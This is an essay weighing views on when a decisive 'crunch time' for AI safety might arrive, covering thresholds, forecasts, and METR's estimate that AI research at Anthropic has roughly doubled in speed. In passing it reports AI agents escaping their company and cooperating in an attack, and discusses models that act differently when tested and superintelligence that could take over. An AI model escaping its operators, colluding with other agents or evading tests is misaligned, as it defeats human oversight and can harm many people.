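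However, the assumption about early systems now looks less secure. Agents that break out of their company and cooperate in an attack show that AI systems can get past a company's safeguards well before they surpass people at everything, even though such agents are a long way from having an independent power base. Whether the tax is low early on depends partly on companies noticing such behaviour in time.

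### The dangerous years for policy

For laws and treaties, Anton Leicht puts the danger slightly earlier, between the wide deployment of human-level AI and the development of superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he argues that voters and politicians will by then care a great deal about AI and be open to drastic measures, some wise and some disastrous. They would make these decisions in bad conditions, partly because of what AI had already done.

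If AI can replace remote workers, many well-off and politically influential people could lose their jobs at about the same time. They might demand anything from a ban on AI to benefits that the state couldn't afford. Countries without access to the best systems could lose whole industries, and some might attack a rival before it became too strong. Governments would also get so many warnings about different problems that they might struggle to tell which mattered.

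Leicht therefore thinks it is too early to work out detailed policies for superintelligence. People know too little about what it will be like, and politicians won't take proposals on the necessary scale seriously until human-level AI is widely deployed. He would work first on the conditions in which governments will make the decisions, such as how well officials understand AI.

Politicians seem to have become receptive sooner than he expected. The White House commitments and Amodei's public argument for a slowdown both came before AI had replaced most remote workers. This strengthens the case for bursts, because some openings will come before the period he describes. Governments may not use these openings well, though, and the commitments in September were fairly modest.

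His argument also depends on a reasonable amount of time passing between human-level AI and superintelligence. He expects the transition to take years, because companies will need to build more computing capacity and find new technical approaches, and businesses will be slow to adopt what already exists. He says most of his argument doesn't apply if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, so it can't be used as evidence against one.

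### A smooth rise can still have a sudden effect

Even if AI improves smoothly, AI research may speed up abruptly. Suppose AI does part of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. When AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 80% it goes five times as fast, and at 90% ten times. If AI's share rises by ten percentage points a year, going from 50% to 60% only raises the speed from two times to two and a half, but going from 90% to 100% removes the human limit. Other limits would remain, such as the supply of chips and the time it takes to run experiments, but a smooth trend could still lead to Cotra's trigger.

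Politics has thresholds too. A bill might gain one supporter a month for two years, but it becomes law only when it has a majority. An adviser who can change one vote has far more leverage in the week of a close vote than a year earlier, even though support grew at the same rate throughout.

A gradual process can still be over quickly. One set of tentative estimates gave about a 25% chance that AI would take less than a year to go from being able to do a fifth of the economy's intellectual work to being able to do all of it, and a 50% chance that this would take less than three years. That would leave very little time to pass a law, even if AI improved by the same amount every week. For AI research alone, the estimated chance of going from a fifth to all of the work in under a year was about 10%. People who agree about what will happen can therefore disagree about how fast it is because they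 are timing different things.

The gradual view and Cotra's are easier to reconcile than they first appear. She told 80,000 Hours that crunch time is just when she expects many hard-to-automate tasks to become easier to automate, and she wants companies to steadily increase the share of their AI labour that goes to safety before then.

She applies the same reasoning to grantmakers. At the time of the interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries, and she thought most of it might go on AI labour instead in a few years. She wanted the organisation to keep testing how much of its own and its grantees' work AI could do, record AI spending separately, and check whether its share of the total was growing fast enough. If AI turned out to be especially good at mathematics, she would consider moving grants towards more mathematical safety research without waiting for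 an intelligence explosion.

She still differs from the midgame view in expecting one period to matter much more than the others. People who expect a series of unpredictable openings have less reason to save their money for any one of them.

### Changing course without a starting signal

The practical objection to the gradual view is that nobody will change what they are doing if nobody announces the start of crunch time. When each month is only slightly more urgent than the last, people always have a decent case for waiting one more. Wiblin imagined running Open Philanthropy and dithering for a long time over whether to commit billions of dollars, for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra thought this was entirely plausible. She added that the organisation's grants usually started with a fairly junior employee and went up through two to four layers of approval, which is a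 poor way to decide whether to spend a billion dollars on one kind of automated research.

The obvious reply is that people can change gradually. Every three months, a company can raise the share of computing power it gives to safety, and a grantmaker can raise its spending on AI labour. Neither has to decide whether crunch time has started. If they turn out to be wrong, they will have wasted a few months' increase instead of the whole fund.

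Increasing spending gradually works less well if the final change has to be very large. A grantmaker that spends 1% of its money on AI labour now and wants to spend 64% in six years could double the share every year, but about half of the total increase would come in the last year. It could instead add about ten percentage points each year, but it might then buy a lot of AI labour before AI was good enough to be worth the money. The share probably has to follow what AI can do, which means that spending must change suddenly if AI's abilities do.

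A researcher can gradually spend more of her week on urgent work, but some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether she resigns or whether a government signs a treaty. People still need a threshold for acting on these decisions, though not everyone needs the same one. A researcher might decide to leave her job when a particular bill reaches committee, and a company might decide to stop a training run when a model fails a particular test.

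## Two views that deny a usable period: it comes too suddenly, or it is not near

Choosing a signal in advance only helps if there is still time to act when it appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubt there will be. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will change the world fast enough for anyone to need such a signal. Although the two pairs agree about very little, neither would advise people to save their effort for crunch time.

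### Small changes with large effects

Many measures of AI progress rise fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is less comforting than it looks, because smooth progress can still have abrupt effects. They make the case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Their first example is nuclear fission. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The outcome depends on how many new neutrons each one produces on average. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons and the average is 0.99, about 43 are left after a thousand rounds. If the average is 1.01, there are about 21 billion. Someone adding uranium a little at a time would move from a reaction that dies out to one that grows rapidly, without any change in the underlying physics.

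They think human evolution shows that intelligence has at least one threshold of this kind. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, with no extra module for engineering. It is three or four times as large, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, and those steps produced a species that could go to the moon.

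AI models can quickly grow by the same factor. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). GPT-4, released roughly four years later, had about 1.8 trillion, according to an unofficial estimate. At that rate, model size quadruples every nine or ten months.

Parameters aren't brain cells, though. By these figures, AI also went through about five fourfold increases in a row, and none opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this because they don't claim to know where the thresholds are. The human advantage may have come from language, from the abstract ideas that made language so useful, or from several abilities that all had to be good enough at once.

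The last possibility would be particularly hard to see coming. Suppose a job requires five skills and goes wrong if any of them fails. A system that is 95% reliable at four of them but only 5% reliable at the fifth, say remembering what it did last week, would finish the job about 4% of the time. Raising the fifth skill to 95% would take it to 77%. The engineers would have fixed one weakness, but everyone else would see a nearly useless system suddenly become competent. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that feedback loops often produce thresholds, and that AI building better AI would be a feedback loop.

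The comparison with evolution is good evidence that thresholds can exist, but weak evidence about how long AI would take to cross one. Human brains took millions of years to reach their present size, which is fast only by evolutionary standards. Christiano's objection that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for research ability applies here too.

Yudkowsky and Soares say AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds, but they expect superintelligence to kill everyone whether it arrives quickly or slowly. They think the chance of a sudden jump mainly affects how early people have to respond.

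### Why there may be no alarm

Yudkowsky's older argument is about how people behave, and it could be right even if AI improves gradually. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley ran in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When students sat in groups of three, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one person would have responded in about 98% of groups. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

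Yudkowsky's explanation is that everyone was trying to look calm while checking how the others reacted. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argues that there will be many signs that human-level AI is coming but no clear alarm, because each sign can be interpreted another way. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned more about how to play chess without general intelligence than about how close general intelligence was. People who say they need more certainty before acting may actually need others to act first.

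Experts are not much help either. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Most other people knew less about the leading projects and had even less chance of foreseeing the breakthroughs.

Yudkowsky also cites a survey of AI researchers that asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 44 years. The survey asked others a very similar question about every occupation, and their figure was 121 years.

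These examples are good reasons to ignore a confident statement that powerful AI is decades away, but they don't rule out designing a useful warning. Wright and Fermi were guessing about inventions that nobody had made, whereas AI companies can measure how much work their systems already do.

Some of the essay is outdated. Yudkowsky imagined prominent heads of AI laboratories still ridiculing the danger when the last missing piece was about to be found, although he said this was only an illustration. By 2026, Amodei and many others at leading AI companies were talking openly about slowing down, and it no longer took much courage to say that AI is dangerous.

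His central prediction has been more accurate. The attack by escaped AI agents in the summer of 2026 was about as clear as a warning could be, but people still didn't agree on what to do. None of the four White House commitments required the companies to slow down.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

If the decisive step might come without warning, people have to do the important safety work beforehand or prevent the step. Yudkowsky and Soares favour preventing it, and they don't want governments to wait until AI is slightly better than people at everything, because there might be very little time left by then.

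In 2017, Yudkowsky's advice was more modest. While raising money for what became MIRI, he had noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still saying "next year" twelve months later. He therefore suggested that anyone who meant to work on alignment later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, do some useful work on it and publish it, even if it was bad. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people who wait will typically do nothing until it is essentially over.

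Cotra expects a more gradual transition. She told 80,000 Hours that on the view in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, developers rather suddenly "crack the code" and build something so intelligent that people are like mice beside it. She thinks there will be intermediate stages first, with weaker AI changing the world a good deal before AI outperforms every human expert. Researchers could study and use those weaker systems. The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved the behaviour of a more capable model is a small example of this.

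People who expect a sudden step can accept all of this and still think it won't be enough. Developers would test their safety methods on systems that couldn't take over, then rely on those methods for systems that could. If a method works on all twenty systems they try, they can be fairly confident that it fails on less than about 14% of similar systems. That figure doesn't apply to a system that differs in some important way, perhaps because it can tell when people are testing it.

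This worry doesn't require a sudden jump. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expect progress to be continuous but very fast once AI automates AI research. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, they agreed that other controls help manage weak systems that aren't reliably aligned. But the three expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

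Whether experience with weaker systems helps therefore depends a lot on how much capability increases from one generation to the next. If the increases are small, a safety method will probably start to fail in small ways before it fails disastrously. If a new generation crosses a real threshold, the method's first failure could be disastrous.

The sudden view would look less likely if, by the end of 2028, a company's AI systems had done nearly all its research for a year or more, yet each new model was only moderately better than the last. This evidence would be stronger if outside researchers had found that safety methods developed on each model kept working on the next. The claim about alarms would look wrong if governments, AI companies and prominent sceptics accepted the same measurement as a sign of danger and acted on it in time.

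Yudkowsky expects people to be about as uncertain as they are now until very near the end, so he would predict years in which nothing dramatic happens. A quiet 2028 would therefore be almost no evidence for or against his view. That makes the view hard to test, though not necessarily false.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. They call AI "normal" but compare its importance to electricity's, and think it might eventually automate most intellectual work, much as machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution. But they expect this to take decades and to leave people plenty to do, including controlling the AI systems.

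Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use, not its development. Before a new capability can change much, a company has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations or laws may have to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk about the essay, Narayanan gives the example of a language model that becomes a code editor. Individuals first use the editor to make simple apps, and highly personalised software might come later.

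Each step has its own speed limit, so speeding up one may not shorten the whole process much. Suppose it takes two years to develop a capability, three to build a good product, five for people to learn to use it and fifteen for organisations to reorganise around it. If AI made the first step instantaneous, the whole process would take 23 years instead of 25.

Talk of rapid adoption can be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving people access to a tool is much quicker than changing how they work. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, despite the obvious drawbacks. The figures they gave in 2025, which will have changed since, show a similar delay with AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released its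 "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

If they are right, important decisions will be spread over many years and many people. A hospital can decline to use a system, an insurer can refuse to cover it, and a regulator can require more tests. Missing any one decision would rarely matter much. There would be no crunch time in Hadshar's sense, because the decisions people can influence would not be concentrated in a short period.

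Narayanan and Kapoor also think people are bad at predicting how AI will affect society, even when they predict the technology quite well. They note that chatbots' effects on some users' mental health surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm, to preparing for one particular emergency.

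In a debate with Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that trying to keep dangerous models from spreading may make the world more fragile, because if the effort fails, nobody will have practised against weaker versions of the problem. If weak models spread first, people can build defences and strengthen them as the models improve. To guard against biological weapons, he would rather screen orders for the necessary materials than pause AI development.

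He doesn't rule out a pause, however. Cotra asked what he would do if an experiment found that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He said some version of a pause might be justified if the evidence was good enough and pausing would keep the capability from attackers.

His case for resilience assumes that defences against weak systems will carry over to strong ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. The assumption seems much safer for cyberattacks, which companies deal with every day, than for a superintelligence that nobody has encountered. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that superintelligence is either a confused idea or impossible, depending on how one defines it.

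They don't claim that AI will stop improving. They say that planning for what comes after the world they describe would be like trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. That is a reasonable limit for a forecast, but it is less reassuring if the period they can't foresee begins in five years instead of fifty.

### The cost of constant urgency

Someone can believe that AI is very dangerous and still think that people who worry about it are too quick to declare an emergency. In 2025, one contributor to discussions among AI safety researchers proposed that if the world still looked fine in 2028, people who had expected disaster should ask whether something besides the evidence had caused their alarm.

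The concern is that distress can make every year seem more desperate than the last, whatever is happening in AI. People who work in that state wear themselves out, and some make life decisions they will regret. Repeated warnings may also make the public less willing to listen to later ones. People who remember *AI 2027* for its date may not know that when it came out, Kokotajlo gave even odds of strong general AI by 2028, and Lifland and Larsen by 2031, according to Asterisk.

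Several people objected that 2028 was a poor choice of date. Many who expect powerful AI fairly soon put it in the 2030s, so they had predicted that things would still be all right in 2028. Someone who in 2025 gave disaster a 10% chance every year would have put the chance of three years without one at 73%, so reaching 2028 safely should change that person's mind only slightly. One suggested alternative was to wait until 2032 or 2034, but a date that late would not help people who were exhausted in 2026.

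A quiet 2028 would also be stronger evidence about when superintelligence is coming than about how dangerous it will be. One critic said that building a superintelligence to find out whether alignment was worth worrying about would be like pulling a trigger to see whether a gun is loaded. AI progress itself might provide better evidence, for example if it slowed even though researchers had very capable coding tools.

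The argument about exhaustion doesn't depend on the date, and it seems right. If the decisive period is years away, someone who never takes a holiday now is likely to be less useful when it comes. Some of the critics agreed, and recommended a calmer pace now and a harder push near the end. By that advice, working as hard as possible until 2028 and then relaxing would be the wrong order. But the advice is hard to follow if, as Yudkowsky thinks, nobody will know when the end is near.

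A reasonable compromise is for people to write down what they expect to see by the end of 2028 and what they would stop doing if it didn't happen. This is useful whichever year they have in mind, as long as they choose the tests before they know the results.

### Slow outside, fast inside

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, disputes nearly every part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, including the claim that AI will spread slowly. Cotra's reply concedes much more. She can accept that hospitals and law firms will take decades to adopt AI, because she is worried about AI companies using their systems mainly to build better ones.

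She thinks she and Narayanan are asking different questions. He asks when AI will have changed the whole economy, which depends on the slowest and most heavily regulated adopters. She asks where the first explosive consequences might occur, which may depend on a handful of companies that adopt AI right away. Even if 1,000 organisations take an average of twenty years to hand over their work to AI, five of them could do it this year without noticeably changing the average. Regulation is also unlikely to slow adoption by criminals.

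Slow diffusion might even make things worse. People who have seen only modest changes at work would have little reason to expect anything dramatic, and might then suddenly encounter a much more capable system.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI companies can't build very general systems on their own. A travel agent learns to handle unusual bookings by making real ones, and they think AI will have to learn similarly, inside real organisations where mistakes have serious consequences. If so, the slow pace of the outside world would keep holding back fast laboratory research. In *Common Ground*, they say that strong general AI would need this kind of feedback and that companies won't get there just by scaling up language models.

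The disagreement is then mostly about transfer, meaning how well skills that AI learns from code, games and simulations work in unfamiliar real situations. Cotra thinks transfer might become very good. Narayanan agreed that if it did, this would count heavily against his speed limits. He also said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably do something like plan a wedding, even if it was far too slow and expensive to sell.

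An impressive new model isn't necessarily evidence against them. They agreed in *Common Ground* that AI might outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but they don't think that would make the corresponding jobs easy to automate. They have also said that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, because it is about how quickly AI's effects spread.

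Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine having full access to an AI company and seeing it rapidly hand over authority to AI, which was leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views. If outsiders could confirm such a handover at a leading company by the end of 2028, it would be the clearest evidence against the normal-technology view. Evidence that AI's skills transfer well to unfamiliar jobs would be nearly as important.

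Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly improving its own design. In September 2025, they thought the field was nowhere near this. Chen and colleagues' experiment with AI agents a year later fell far short of full self-improvement, but it makes that judgement look less certain.

An ordinary-looking economy at the end of 2028 would be only weak evidence that they are right, though, because both sides predicted it. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also expected the world to look basically the same in early 2029, with strong general AI probably arriving a little later.

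### Opposite policies, similar speeds

Some of the hostility between these camps may come from different expectations about how fast AI will change society if nobody intervenes. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who fear catastrophe expect AI to overturn society in perhaps a week to five years, and want to slow this down to about ten years. She said reasonable supporters of faster AI expect it to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and want to cut red tape so that it takes about 35. Wiblin remarked that both groups might want the same pace, with the change taking perhaps ten or twenty years.

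Cotra's own figures don't quite match, but they are surprisingly close. Someone who expects a year and someone who expects a century differ by a factor of 100, but the ten years and 35 years they want differ by a factor of only 3.5.

They will still disagree about almost any fixed policy. A rule that made AI's effects take ten times as long to arrive would give the first person the ten years she wanted, but the second would expect it to delay the benefits for a thousand years. They might agree more easily on a rule that slowed AI only if progress inside the companies passed a certain speed, because the second person would expect it never to apply.

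Such a rule would require reliable information about what the companies are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor already support this kind of transparency, as do Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Their joint statement calls for AI companies to be open about their safety measures, for independent audits and for more technical expertise in government. All five think rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. Narayanan also told Cotra that he strongly supported monitoring how companies use AI internally, which he considered a much lighter restriction than stopping the spread of open models.

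Yudkowsky and Soares's view doesn't fit this compromise. They think a superintelligence that arrives after ten years would be as deadly as one that arrives after one, so they see the extra nine years as valuable only if people use them to stop it from being built.

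## Whether AI research is speeding up, and whether the start would be noticed

A rule that slows AI only when progress inside the companies gets too fast works only if someone can measure that progress. METR tried to do this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

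METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

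The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, says the company's models have climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends partly on the period chosen for comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration fell to a factor of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because the older Anthropic scores understated how fast AI was already improving. If the true earlier rate was 14 points a year instead of 10, the past year's 19 points represent an acceleration of about 1.4, not 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that the index may exaggerate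 the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

### A step or a slope

A year of fast progress could be a one-time jump or the start of a lasting speedup, and the two look the same in the first year. Suppose an index of AI progress normally rises by 10 points a year. If one unusually large model adds an extra 10 points, the index rises by 20 that year and by 10 the next. If research itself has become twice as fast, the index rises by 20 in both years.

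The philosopher Toby Ord thinks part of Anthropic's gain was a one-off jump, because its Mythos model came from a much bigger training run and such runs usually bring one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) explains his argument. After allowing for the jump, he gets an acceleration of about 1.4. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company whose compute grows steadily can still put an unusually large share of it into one model.

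Later models are better evidence against a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate. Anthropic also gave METR scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, and those scores stay on the steeper line. Anthropic's estimates have risen as it has added newer models, from at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 in September to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR's subsequent estimate was 1.9.

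That makes a gradual change more likely than a sudden one, though the evidence is only three models over about four months. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic left in. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, it would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The public report leaves out most of the reasoning behind this guess. One reason it does include is that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. METR thinks other factors probably contributed at the beginning.

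In informal Slack polls, employees gave much larger figures, saying that Anthropic's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, with good reason. In the spring of 2025, it randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 of their own tasks. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people probably haven't become better at judging their own speed.

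Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure by a different route. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report. She starts from a simple model of AI capability:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

Compute multipliers are better algorithms and designs that get more out of the same chips. AI assistance speeds up the search for them but doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips. Suppose training compute and multipliers each used to contribute half the growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, multipliers must grow three times as fast as before for total growth to double. If multipliers used to contribute two-thirds, they must grow two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

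Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of finding multipliers = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. New ideas also get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, so she thinks the necessary increase in labour may now be about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day outside.

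Small disagreements about the acceleration make a large difference to the labour required. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as Ord thinks, and each factor used to contribute half the growth, the multipliers need to grow only 1.8 times as fast. That takes about 3.2 times as much labour, compared with nine times for a full doubling. So the agreement between Cotra's tenfold figure and the employees' twelvefold figure is interesting, but hers comes from a rough model and theirs from a poll that METR barely trusts.

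### Other measures of the pace

METR's time horizons are the best-known public measure. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the length of tasks models complete with 50% success had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later measurements put the doubling time at about four months. At the 89-day rate, task length grows about seventeenfold in a year, compared with eightfold at the four-month rate.

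The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes up a large share of companies' computing power. If reinforcement learning caused the speedup, it came from a new way of training rather than from AI doing research. The speedup also began around 2024, when AI could do very little research on its own. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a model had already reached that limit by the spring of 2026, so these measurements can't show whether progress sped up again last summer.

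Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", with people still supervising. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by the middle of 2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the figures, though, and the index doesn't measure how fast the work goes. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's higher estimate came two months later and included newer models.

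OpenAI measures how often its agents complete real research tasks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun, read the company's results in September as roughly flat. In newer data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), however, the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and an agent that completes twice as many tasks doesn't necessarily make the company's models improve any faster. For example, a researcher who needs four linked tasks done still has to do the fourth if an agent completes only three.

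Agents have done worse when someone else judges the research as a whole. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases from a single date can't show whether progress is sudden or gradual, but they suggest that AI could already write the code while still finding it hard to choose good experiments and interpret them.

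Some people have looked for acceleration in revenue instead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He added that this might mean little, because OpenAI was growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would increase as Anthropic's share of the total rose, even if neither company sped up. For example, if one company has $4 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while another has $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the next.

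### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough that the next improvement comes sooner, even though it is harder to find. Doubling the speed of research is not enough by itself. Suppose a new model makes research 50% faster, but its successor takes twice as much work. The successor will take a third longer to develop than the new model did, and the acceleration will fade. If the new model makes research two and a half times as fast, its successor will take 20% less time.

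Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's report doesn't refute this, since it mainly estimates one change in speed. METR says progress could accelerate further, and it found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

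Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. 80,000 Hours describes what compounding might look like: the last two years' worth of progress took one year, so the next might take six months, then three months, then six weeks. The periods from six months onward would total less than a year, however many there were. But the repeated halving is an assumption, and a single doubling of the pace is very little evidence for it.

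Experiments also suggest that AI has not yet closed the self-improvement loop. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a review of work up to 21 November, counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it keeps its improvements and uses them to improve itself again. One project, ELITE, raised its score on a software-engineering test from 60.0% to 85.6% by modifying the tools and instructions around a model, but did not change the model itself. In another, a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own parameters and improved for eight rounds in a row, gaining 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. The method didn't help smaller models and sometimes made them worse.

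In one study that Huxiu reviews, checking whether a change had helped accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost. Even if AI did everything else for free, the same budget would pay for only 7% to 34% more rounds of making and checking changes. Better AI might make checking cheaper too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect checking to be where automated alignment research goes wrong.

### Forecasts of different things

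Forecasts of powerful AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts strong general AI. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and another with a harder set of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks experts and "superforecasters" (people with good forecasting records) about AI that outperforms most professionals.

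| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Even-odds date | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: Kokotajlo | April 2025 | 2028 | Strong general AI, roughly at human level across intellectual work |
| AI Futures Project: Lifland and Larsen | April 2025 | 2031 | The same |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | July 2026 | August 2028 | One system that passes a chat-based Turing test, a language test, a mathematics exam and a video game |
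| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | October 2032 | One system that passes a harder Turing test, knowledge and programming tests, and assembles a model car |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job |
| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 | The same |

The FRI dates would be later if they were not conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. None of these events is the automation of AI research. A system could pass every test for weakly general AI without speeding up research, and AI could automate research while still unable to assemble a model car.

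All these forecasts also came before METR's report, which changed some well-informed people's minds. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. According to 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt now says the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely, and Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

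### Why benchmark scores make poor alarms

Benchmarks become less informative as models approach a perfect score. A model that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its errors, but its score has risen by only one point. METR's time horizons have a similar problem with the longest tasks, where a model that can do work that takes a person twenty hours may look much like one that can do sixty hours' worth. Companies and researchers can write harder tests, but this takes time, and it gets more difficult as the tasks get longer.

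Test scores can also understate the kind of progress that matters. 80,000 Hours cites METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't risen much faster, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Scores can also overstate progress if companies train their models to do well on popular tests.

Outsiders usually see a model's scores only when the company releases it. In this case they would have missed the three models whose scores were most useful for telling a gradual rise from a sudden jump. If a company stopped releasing its best models so that it could use them for research, public scores might look flat while progress inside the company was speeding up.

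### What companies publish and what the law requires

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she wanted data on how much AI speeds up real research, to compare with benchmark results. She wants companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores at fixed intervals, whether or not they have released the models. She also wants to know how much of the companies' code AI both writes and reviews, how productive their research has actually become, and when their systems have seriously misbehaved.

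Her emphasis on review seems right, because a rapid rise in the share of code that nobody checks would be more alarming than a rise in the share that AI writes. Huxiu reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of code changes involved very little human interaction. The 75% figure alone would make Google's programmers seem much less involved than they are.

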